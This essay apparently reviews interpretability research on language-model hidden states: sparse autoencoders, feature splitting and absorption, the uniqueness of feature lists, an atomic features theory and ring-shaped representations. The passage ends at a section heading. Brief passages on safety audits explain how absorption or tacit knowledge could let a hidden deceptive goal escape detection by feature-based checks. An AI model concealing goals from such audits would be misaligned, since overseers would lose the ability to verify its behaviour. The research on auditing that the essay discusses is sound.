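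Something similar could happen with real prompts if each prompt's hidden state contains a lot of information that no other prompt shares. The effect would be much the same as giving every point an extra dimension of its own and moving it about 7.1 along that dimension, which adds the same amount, 100, to the squared distance between every pair of points. The clumps in the plot could then reflect a small shared component in hidden states that are otherwise very different.

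The plots still have some value, because adding a constant does not change which points are nearest to each other. They suggest that a prompt's nearest neighbours tend to be about the same subject, but they don't show how wide the gaps are. Chytas and Singh also report that the original hidden states for questions about invented authors had higher cosine similarity when the questions were about the same author, especially at layer 24. This comparison avoids the distortion of t-SNE, but the questions cover only a few chosen subjects and leave out whatever lies between them. A prompt comparing Gandalf with Dumbledore would better test whether the gap between two fictional worlds is empty.

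The centroids are useful whether or not they are attractors. When Chytas and Singh blocked answers whose hidden states were too similar to an author's centroid, they caught more than 90% of the questions about authors the model was supposed to forget, with little loss of general ability. Subtracting a centroid for toxic text lowered Llama2-7B's toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7. Subtraction uses the centroid as a direction, so it can work even if hidden states do not gather around a point.

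## Sparse autoencoders and the search for a complete list of features

On the dictionary reading, each hidden state is a sum of a few directions from a finite list, and the states need not cluster around points. The main tool for searching for such a list is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE returns a list of latents whatever the hidden states look like, so researchers have tested the dictionary reading by making the list longer, retraining the SAE from a different initialization, and examining what the list leaves out.

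### From 512 latents to 34 million

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of activity from the 512 neurons in its feedforward block. One team member then scored a mixed sample of latents and neurons on how well a single explanation fitted each, without knowing which were which. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning that the scorer could not form a hypothesis. The median for latents was 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

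They also measured how much of the block's contribution to the model's predictions the latents captured. Replacing the block's activity with a reconstruction from 4,096 latents worsened the predictions 21% as much as silencing the block did. For the largest list, trained with a weak sparsity penalty, the figure was 5.5%. When they shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result, many latents responded to single tokens and the rest made little sense, so the original latents seem to reflect something the model had learned.

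Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of that set. But they also considered theories on which asking for the "correct number of features" is not a well-posed question.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and their sum explained at least 65% of the variation in the hidden states. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to it in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

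Over a sample of 10 million tokens, 65% of the latents in the longest list were never active, compared with 35% for the middle list and 2% for the shortest. That leaves about 11.7, 2.7 and 1.0 million latents in use, respectively. Claude could name every London borough when asked, and tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the longest list. The frequency of a concept in the training text was a good predictor of whether the list included it, so covering rarer concepts would require still longer lists.

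### One latent becomes several

A longer list adds missing concepts, but it also often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their list of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The list of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters in base64 strings, one for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. The list of 16,384 had many more for base64.

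Some of these distinctions clearly help the model. Its tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token with a single digit can't precede another digit. The latent for digits therefore supports a digit as the next token much less than the latent for letters does.

Splitting is compatible with the dictionary reading if each longer list is a more detailed version of the same underlying list. But Bricken and colleagues found that latents both split and merged from one list to the next. The distinctions also became very fine, with more than a hundred latents in one list responding mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A model that stored "the" and "physics" separately would need only those two entries to represent "the" in a physics text. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the model needed some combined entries, because they allow more precise predictions about which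 nouns follow "the" in physics. They also recognised that the sparsity penalty might be creating such entries, since the penalty is lower for one active latent than for two.

### General latents with gaps

Splitting does little harm when the narrower latents are easy to recognise. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a less obvious problem they call feature absorption, in which a general latent remains on the list but does not activate in some of the cases it seems to cover.

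They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word and looked for latents that tracked each letter. In one SAE, a latent for "starts with S" was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could identify its first letter. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Switching off this latent affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other. The effect disappeared when they removed the latent's component along the "starts with S" direction, which showed that the latent for "short" supplied the first-letter information in place of the general one.

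The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and the meaning of "short" is the direction (0, 1). The hidden state for "sock" is then (1, 0), if we ignore its meaning, and the one for "short" is (1, 1). Two different lists can rebuild both words perfectly, but they differ in the total strength of their active latents, which the penalty keeps low:

| List | Total strength for "sock" | Total strength for "short" |
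|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

Training pushes the autoencoder toward the second list, in which the latent for "starts with S" does not activate on "short". This doesn't make reconstruction worse, because "short" always starts with S and so no hidden state contains the direction (0, 1) alone.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, and the two independent features were unaffected. The dictionary reading was true of this data by construction, so absorption is a fault of the method and doesn't count against the reading itself.

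Chanin and colleagues found this fault in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with longer lists and fewer active latents. They consider their measure an underestimate because it counted only cases where the general latents were inactive and a single other latent clearly dominated. This is a danger for safety audits because a latent that seems to track deception could be inactive on one kind of deception, while a narrower latent that nobody has connected with deception is active instead.

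### Missing latents and composite latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a definitive list of features would have to be unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that its units do not break down further. They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 latents.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller sparse autoencoder's list of features is complete by adding latents from a larger one, a method it calls SAE stitching. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the latent contributes information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already covered that information, and the sum now includes it twice. In that case, the new latent can replace the similar latents already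 there. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper sorts latents by cosine similarity. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller autoencoder tended to reduce the error, and the paper counts these as new.

Of the 1,536 latents on the second-shortest list, 657 were new compared with the shortest list, which had 768. One of the new latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and even the most similar latents on the shorter list had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the shorter list's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the longer list's error was 0.29 higher.

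The reconstruction error kept falling as the lists grew, though by less each time. The first doubling, from 768 to 1,536 latents, reduced it by 18%, and the last, from 49,152 to 98,304, by 6%. The lists in this range were therefore incomplete, but a larger finite list could still be complete.

The test of atomicity is a bigger problem for the dictionary reading, because it suggests that longer lists also get worse in one respect. If a model stores three colours and three shapes separately, a list of six latents describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A list of nine can have a latent for every combination and describe the blue square with just one. The sparsity penalty favours the list of nine, although the six are the model's real units.

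To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions in another SAE's list. They used it to describe each of 49,152 latents as a sum of about four meta-latents from a set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the rugby latent included sport, Ireland and words starting with R.

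As a check, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with a similar number of latents, which suggests that some entries on the longer list are combinations of entries on shorter lists.

The meta-latents are not necessarily the atomic units. They explained only 55% of the variation among the directions, and Leask and colleagues chose the number of meta-latents in advance, as with any SAE. They say their methods do not identify canonical units, and they are unsure whether such units exist. The results don't point to an obvious length for the list of features, since short lists miss features and long ones combine them.

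### Different starts, different lists

Uniqueness is easier to test, because researchers can train the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one feedforward block of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

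The order of the latents on a list is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent with a different one on the other list and maximizes the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by input vectors and matching by output vectors both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the latents met this standard, and only 30% did with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. The similarities fell into two groups, one high and one low, so the exact threshold matters less.

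Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one list had no counterpart in the other eight. The nine lists combined would therefore contain about 100,000 latents that appear only once, three times as many as a single list holds. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in another run had a similarity of just 0.10. Latents that appeared in more runs were easier to interpret on average.

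These results seem to conflict with earlier ones. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from two separately trained transformers and found a median correlation of 0.72 between each latent's activity and that of its closest match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Previous studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared between runs. The SAEs in those earlier studies had fewer latents and used a penalty on the latents' total strength, whereas Paulo and Belrose mostly used the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents. When they compared the two designs on GPT-2, SAEs with the older penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did.

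Agreement also rose with longer training, so some of the differences may come from imperfect training. But it fell as the lists got longer, when it should have risen if longer lists were approaching the true one. This isn't decisive, because rarely active latents were the least likely to recur and longer lists probably contain more of them. Paulo and Belrose note that SAE training has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment improves) and that different runs may approximate the same nonlinear feature with different directions. They conclude that an SAE divides the space in a useful way but does not provide a universal list of the features a model uses.

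### What the sums leave out

Two different lists could still each fully account for every hidden state. In practice, all SAEs leave a remainder. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines whether the remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models consists of features that a longer list would capture.

If the remainder consists of features the SAE missed, it should be a sum of those features' directions. Since features lie almost at right angles to one another, a linear readout of the hidden state gives a good estimate of each missing feature's strength. A linear map should therefore predict the remainder from the hidden state. Engels and colleagues fitted such maps on 150,000 hidden states and tested them on another 97,000. The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the remainder, depending on the SAE, and typically about half.

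As the lists grew longer, the predictable part of the remainder shrank, as expected if longer lists find more features. The unpredictable part, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models when the number of active latents was held fixed. It fell somewhat in certain other layers. If the trend in the middle layers continues, longer lists alone will never explain the whole hidden state there.

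Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part and found modest differences. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both parts contribute to the model's predictions, since adding either one back to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to its size.

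The constant remainder does not prove that hidden states contain something other than features. An SAE uses thresholds to determine which latents are active, so its errors can be nonlinear even if the hidden state is purely a sum of features. Engels and colleagues partly tested this explanation by replacing the SAE's estimates of the latents' strengths with better ones found by a slower search. This reduced the total unexplained variation by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The search used the same directions as the SAE, however, so the nonlinear part could still result from a poor list of directions.

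One of their results supports the dictionary reading. A linear map predicted the squared length of the whole hidden state almost perfectly, as it should if the state is a sum of features nearly at right angles to each other. The same prediction was much less accurate for the nonlinear error.

### Knowledge without a feature

Better training might fix some of these problems, but Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that even a perfect list of features would fully describe a model. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith points out that this requires two assumptions: that every feature a model uses is a direction (the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis), and that a person can understand each feature in isolation. If both were true, a large enough list would describe the model completely.

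The second assumption requires simple concepts for the entries to match. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" could be a separate feature or a variation on "dog". An entry's role may also depend on context. In small models, Smith found latents that, in one kind of sentence, tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these latents seemed to have a more specific meaning when judged by the texts on which they were most active.

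Smith's main argument against the first assumption is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess player may picture the board, but must then decide how to move on the imagined board, which is much the same problem. If every such decision required consulting another inner picture or rule, the process would never end, so at some point the player must simply act in accordance with the rules. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many possible continuations favoured it. The program stores the choice, but may not store the reasons anywhere. A bacterium also behaves as if it were trying to spread its genes, although nothing inside it represents that goal.

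The argument offers another explanation for the missing London boroughs. Templeton and colleagues speculated that there could be orders of magnitude more features than their longest list contained. Smith thinks a major reason for such estimates is that models can state facts for which nobody has found a feature. But this implies undiscovered features only if a model can't state a fact without having a feature for it.

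Tacit knowledge is more of a problem for safety audits than for the dictionary reading. It could lie in how the model turns one hidden state into the next, even if every hidden state is a sum of features from the list. An auditor could then check every feature on the list and still miss a goal that the model pursues without representing it. This is a serious objection to any guarantee based on a complete list, but the examples don't show that language models have such goals. AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. Smith also accepts that a search for explicit features can find examples of dangerous behaviour, even if it cannot rule out others.

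In the comments, one reader argued that current methods may be unable to tell whether the catalogue fails because some features are not directions or because they are all directions, but ones that people cannot interpret. The reader had also helped test steering on many concepts and took the poor results for many of them as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. Smith agreed that the two assumptions are separate and replied that the strong hypothesis should be testable. If it is true, a wide enough or well-tuned SAE should converge on a fixed set of features, perhaps with a visible change in its error curve. Smith knew of no evidence of this, even in toy models. Chanin and colleagues' work with artificial data is not a clear exception, because they gave the SAE exactly as many latents as there were features.

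Another reader offered a reason to expect directions. When a model has to make a decision, a boundary separates the two outcomes, and a single direction runs at right angles to it. If the model also combines several properties freely, each property can have its own part of the space. Properties that it combines but doesn't use to make decisions could take up several dimensions. Smith considered the question empirical and found the many known examples of directions more convincing than theoretical arguments.

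A third reader rejected tacit representation and insisted that all computation involves representation, though the representation may be weak for complicated problems. A fourth asked whether a mathematical measure of how hard a function is to learn could separate explicit from tacit knowledge. Smith answered that difficulty is a property of the task, but a system can do the same task, such as ranking chess moves, with an explicit rule, a search or a neural network.

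### Nested lists

Researchers have had some success in repairing absorption, which comes from the way SAEs are trained. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several lists at once, each containing the shorter ones like a set of Russian dolls. They choose a series of lengths m₁, m₂ and so on, and require the first m₁ latents to rebuild the hidden state as well as they can alone, then the first m₂, up to the full list:

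‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥₙ‖²

Here ĥ₁ is the reconstruction from the first m₁ latents, ĥ₂ the one from the first m₂, and so on. In the earlier example, suppose that the shortest list contains only the latent for "starts with S". The squared error of this list is 1² + 1² = 2 if the latent is inactive on "short", but 1 if it is active. Absorption now increases this error, so general latents tend to stay active while later ones add the details.

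On artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the nested one recovered the true features almost exactly. Bussmann and colleagues also traced a case of absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to words such as "she" and "girl" and to names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer responded to "Lily" because a latent for that name had taken over that response. On Gemma-2-2B, nested SAEs had less absorption and fewer composite latents than ordinary ones. Their performance on practical tasks often held steady or improved as the number of latents grew, while other designs got worse.

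A nested list is tidier, but it is not clearly closer to being unique. Researchers still choose its total length and either the lengths of the inner lists or a rule for drawing them at random, and these choices affect which latents count as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training does not fully solve the problems of SAEs, and that latents could still be less redundant and more stable in meaning. Nested SAEs also reconstruct hidden states slightly less accurately than ordinary ones, so they leave more unexplained.

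Removing absorption also wouldn't necessarily make different runs learn the same features. Absorption is more common in SAEs with fewer active latents, but Paulo and Belrose found that runs of such SAEs had more features in common. If absorption were the main cause of the differences between runs, these runs should have had fewer features in common.

An SAE could impose a stricter order by arranging its latents in a tree, with each specific latent under one general latent. This would work for "short" and "starts with S", but not for the Einstein latent, which combines science, fame and Germany. The tree would have to place it under only one of these or repeat it under several, and either arrangement could reflect the SAE's design more than the model's structure.

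## The theory that features are atoms

SAEs return different lists of latents when researchers change the length of the list or the random starting weights, which seems to count against a model having one true list of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that we should expect this disagreement even if the true list exists. They assume that it does, prove what SAEs of different sizes should then find, and check the predictions on two models.

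### Sums that can be undone

The theory rests on one postulate:

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the model's vector for a text x, and z(x) lists the strengths of M features. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero. Each column of the matrix A is the direction of one feature, so this is the dictionary reading as an exact equality. Peng and colleagues call the M features atoms.

They also require that the vector f(x) determine the strengths z(x). Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8) could be the third feature at strength 1, or the first at 0.6 plus the second at 0.8. If only one feature can be active at a time, only the first description is possible. If two can be active, the vector doesn't determine which description is right.

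In general, two descriptions that use K features each can differ in at most 2K features. If both gave the same vector, some combination of at most 2K directions would cancel to zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) therefore states that the strengths are unique if the spark, the smallest number of directions that can cancel each other, is greater than 2K. In the example the spark is 3, which is enough for K = 1 but not for K = 2. Peng and colleagues set a slightly stronger condition, that no combination of at most 2K directions comes close to cancelling, so that a small error in the vector causes only a small error in the strengths.

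### Room for more features than dimensions

As in superposition, M has to be much larger than the number of dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard argument to show how much room there is. Draw m random directions in d dimensions by setting each coordinate to either +1/√d or −1/√d. The probability that any two of them have a cosine similarity above μ or below −μ is less than

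m² × exp(−dμ² ÷ 2)

If this value is below 1, a set of m directions within the limit must exist. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions for a limit of 0.1 and about 10 billion for a limit of 0.15.

The number of features active at once is a tighter constraint. When a linear map reads off one feature, each other active feature can add interference of up to μ, so k active features can add as much as kμ. To read any of a million features with an error below 0.5 while eight are active, μ must be 1/16, and the formula then gives about 14,000 dimensions. With 16 active features, it gives about 57,000. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout needs at least about k² log(m/k) ÷ log k dimensions, up to a constant factor, however the features are arranged, and that about k² log m are enough. Adding a threshold to the readout barely reduces the number of dimensions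 needed.

Nonlinear methods need far fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, recovers a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. One of its methods picks the set of strengths with the smallest total among those that would produce the observed vector. With this method, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, again up to a constant, so doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed instead of quadrupling them.

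The atomic theory needs only the weaker, nonlinear kind of recovery, so there could be atoms that a model's next layer cannot read in one step. An SAE could also have trouble finding these atoms, because its encoder is a single linear map followed by a threshold. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that this encoder is too simple to find the solutions that uniqueness proofs cover. It adds that researchers don't know whether the lists SAEs learn meet the conditions of those proofs.

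### Why the list would be unique

Even if everyone could work out the strengths from a known list of atoms, a completely different list might describe the same vectors equally well. To rule this out, Peng and colleagues assume that, for every set of K atoms, some texts combine them in so many proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces can contain all their strengths. For two atoms, the strengths can be plotted as points in a plane, and no finite number of lines through the origin can contain them all.

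Their first theorem compares the atomic list with any other list that rebuilds every vector exactly and allows the strengths to be recovered. If the texts are rich, no such list can rebuild every vector with fewer than K features per text. A list with the same length and the same K must be the atomic list in a different order. A shorter list must use at least 2K features for some texts. The theorem does not rule out longer lists that also use more features per text.

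Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and could invent the word "sidewalktree" for it. If "tree" is (1, 0) and "sidewalk" is (0, 1), then "sidewalktree" is (1, 1). Strengths cannot be negative, so this person needs a second new word, "nosidewalk", or (0, −1), to describe a tree alone, and a third, "notree", or (−1, 0), to describe a sidewalk alone.

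| Scene | Vector | Words needed with "tree" and "sidewalk" | Words needed with the three invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree beside a sidewalk | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Tree alone | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Sidewalk alone | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Small tree beside a wide sidewalk | (1, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The invented vocabulary is longer and saves a word only in the everyday scene.

A better trick would be to keep "tree" and "sidewalk" and add "sidewalktree", which describes each of the first three scenes in one word. This trick fails under richness, because the small tree beside the wide sidewalk still takes two words, as does every other new proportion unless it gets its own word. The proof relies on the same fact, that finitely many lines cannot cover a plane. A rival list can therefore handle all mixtures of K atoms only if a single group of its entries covers every mixture. The proof uses this to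 show that a rival using fewer than 2K features per text has a different entry for each atom, so it cannot be shorter than the list of atoms.

The theorem therefore applies only if features have graded strengths. If trees and sidewalks were either present or absent, the three-word list would describe every scene exactly with at most one word, so it would be a legitimate rival. The theorem thus cannot support the view that there is a unique list of atoms and that each one is strictly on or off.

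Peng and colleagues provide computer-checked proofs, so any doubts concern the assumptions. Taken literally, richness requires infinitely many texts, because the strengths in a finite collection always lie on finitely many lines. It also requires every set of K atoms to occur together, and it fails if one atom never occurs without another, as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Most importantly, the theorem assumes the postulate. It shows that a sparse, exact and recoverable list would be unique under these conditions, but not that a model has one.

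### Which atoms a short list finds

Researchers don't know M, and their SAEs are probably much too short to hold every atom. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. It considers a list of m entries that uses up to K of them per text and has a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. The list then contains a close match for every atom with

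pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M.

Suppose there are five atoms, each text contains exactly one, and their shares are 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 5%. A list with three entries leaves out 10% in total. If C were 2, the theorem would guarantee matches for the first two atoms, since each has a share of at least 20%. With four entries, only 5% is left out, and the guarantee extends to the third atom. Longer lists thus keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

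The principle requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that the atoms' strengths vary widely. The guarantee is also weak. If an atom's share falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the list's length, m, so making the list 32 times as long increases that number less than sixfold. In simulations with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions and eight atoms active at a time, SAEs found many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

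A third theorem covers families in which a child atom, such as "cat", is active only when its parent, such as "pet", is active too. A long enough list should have a separate latent for the parent and for each child, active whenever that atom is. The directions are no longer unique, because one can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and raise the parent's strength to compensate. But this doesn't change which texts activate each latent.

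### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions. Many latents in a short list should reappear in every longer one, SAEs trained on different texts should share many latents, and a long enough list should contain both parents and children.

They tested these on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector so that a search system can compare it with others. The researchers collected about 90 million vectors from each model and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. The smallest SAE allowed 32 active latents per text, and the largest allowed 128.

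To test the first prediction, they matched the latents of each SAE one to one with those of every larger SAE, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows how many latents had a match in all the larger SAEs.

| Latents in the SAE | Larger SAEs compared | Gemini | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) |
| 4,096 | 5 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) |
| 32,768 | 2 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) |

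The number of persistent latents grows with the size of the SAE, as predicted, but their share of all latents does not. Even with only two larger SAEs to compare against, more than half of the latents at size 32,768 had no partner in at least one of them. When the researchers compared latents by their activity on the same texts instead of by their directions, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted at size 4,096.

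To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched, depending on the pair of collections. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%. Some of the collections overlap, which makes matches easier for both methods. A randomly chosen matched latent was more common in both collections than a randomly chosen unmatched one about 84% to 93% of the time, depending on the comparison.

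The third test used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. For each category, the researchers looked for the single latent that best identified its members. The average score at every level of all three hierarchies was highest in one of the two largest SAEs. Some parent categories vanished and then returned, as predicted. The next table shows how often the best latent for "starts with A" in Gemini was active on words with four different beginnings.

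| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, most of those words instead activated separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest SAE had both these narrower latents and the general one.

### Splitting and random starts

Peng and colleagues explain the path with "molecules", their term for latents that mix several atoms. Suppose that texts about cats have the vector "pet" + "cat" and texts about dogs have "pet" + "dog". An SAE with one latent for these texts learns mostly "pet", with a little of "cat" and "dog", and this latent is active on all of them. With two latents, it learns "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", so neither is active on all the texts. With three, it can learn the atoms separately, and the "pet" latent is again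 active on all the texts.

In the last step each text needs two active latents instead of one, so the SAE must allow enough of them. The SAE with 2,048 latents allowed 32 active latents, while the largest allowed 128. When the researchers allowed 128 in the smaller SAEs too, the dip for "starts with A" disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, the table is weaker evidence that longer lists bring parents back, because the number of active latents increased along with the length.

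Molecules could also explain why some latents have several meanings. A Gemini latent from the SAE of size 4,096 was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The researchers could approximate its direction with 17 latents from the largest SAE, which had separate latents for these topics. On this account, the Albert Einstein latent that Leask and colleagues broke down would also be a molecule. Peng and colleagues make a similar diagnosis of the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, where the latents for San Francisco landmarks had similar directions. They think the sparsity penalty was too strong, and predict that the directions would be less similar if the SAEs could use more latents at once.

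They answer the problem of random starts by saying that different runs agree on the common atoms and fill the rest of the list differently. At three sizes, two Gemini SAEs with different starts shared 470 of 512 latents, 3,564 of 4,096, and 17,856 of 32,768. The share fell from 92% to 54% as the SAEs grew, but the theorem guarantees only a growing number of atoms, not a constant share of the list.

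That still leaves almost half of the latents in the longest list unexplained. These unmatched latents could be rare atoms that each run picks up by chance, molecules, or products of imperfect training. They could also be arbitrary pieces of something that isn't a sum of atoms. We can't use the recovery principle to choose between these explanations, because it applies only to latents in the guaranteed group.

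### How strong the evidence is

Thousands of SAE latents persist across changes in size, data and starting weights, which makes it harder to dismiss them as arbitrary. But without a value for C, the theory does not predict whether 40% or 90% of latents should persist, and any failure could mean that the list was too short or allowed the wrong number of active latents. PCA is also an easy baseline to beat. A harder one would be the number of latents that persist when SAEs are trained on artificial vectors with the same overall statistics as the real ones but no atoms.

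The choice of models further limits the conclusion. An embedding summarises a finished text, but a hidden state in a generating model must also carry the information later layers use to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. They did not test whether changing an atom changes a model's behaviour, and their count of matching latents does not measure how much of each vector the latents leave out. The postulate allows no remainder, but Engels and colleagues found one in language models, and in some layers it stayed roughly constant as the lists grew.

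Accurate reconstruction would not settle the question either. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) generated 64-dimensional vectors from 256 known features, with four to eight active on average. None of 200 SAEs with the older penalty on total strength recovered all 256 features, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. On average they used 75 to 123 latents per vector, more than the number of dimensions, so they could rebuild the vectors without finding the features. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method also failed, though a third had too few latents to succeed. Even in the best group of runs, only 4.6% of the features had a close match. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

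This shows that a standard SAE can miss a true list even when one exists. It doesn't contradict the recovery principle, which assumes that the SAE uses the right number of latents and comes close to the lowest possible error for such lists. The SAEs in the simulations by Peng and colleagues did much better, with a strict limit on active latents and eight times as many dimensions.

Peng and colleagues also raise the possibility that different models share the same atoms but give them different directions. They compared how latents in the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs activated on the same texts. About 11,000 pairs of latents had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had a correlation of at least 0.5, including pairs for trade tariffs and for trigonometric half-angle formulas. That is a striking overlap between separately trained models, but it covers only about 8% of each SAE's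 latents at the higher threshold and 21% at the lower one.

### Rings built from atoms

Peng and colleagues argue that atoms with correlated strengths can produce curved arrangements of hidden states, which seem to directly challenge a theory of separate directions. Embeddings of the days of the year, for example, often form a ring. The researchers gave Gemini the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and selected twelve latents related to months from the largest SAE. A plot based only on the strengths of these latents, not their directions, reproduced the ring. Eight latents for colours similarly reproduced the arrangement of 374 colours.

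Suppose the twelve months have directions at right angles to one another. If each date activated only its own month, always at the same strength, the dates would fall on twelve equally distant points, with January no closer to February than to July. But if "January" weakens towards the end of the month while "February" strengthens, and so on through the year, the points move gradually from one direction to the next and form a loop as December gives way to January.

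A ring is therefore compatible with the dictionary reading, but it makes the list less certain. The uniqueness theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur together, and January and July would never be active together in these dates. A list with an entry for each half-month might describe the same ring just as well. Peng and colleagues chose the latents by exploring the data, so the plots show that atoms can produce a ring, not that they did. Shi and colleagues consider the interpretation of circles contested because correlated one-dimensional features can also produce them. Yao and colleagues point out that a feature can be linear without being one-dimensional, so the whole ring could be a single feature that occupies a plane.

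## The days of the week: seven states or a circle

Most experiments on rings have used the days of the week. Researchers agree that language models arrange the seven days around a ring in calendar order. They disagree about whether the space between Monday and Tuesday holds in-between values such as "late on Monday", or whether the ring is seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them.

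### Corners of a simplex

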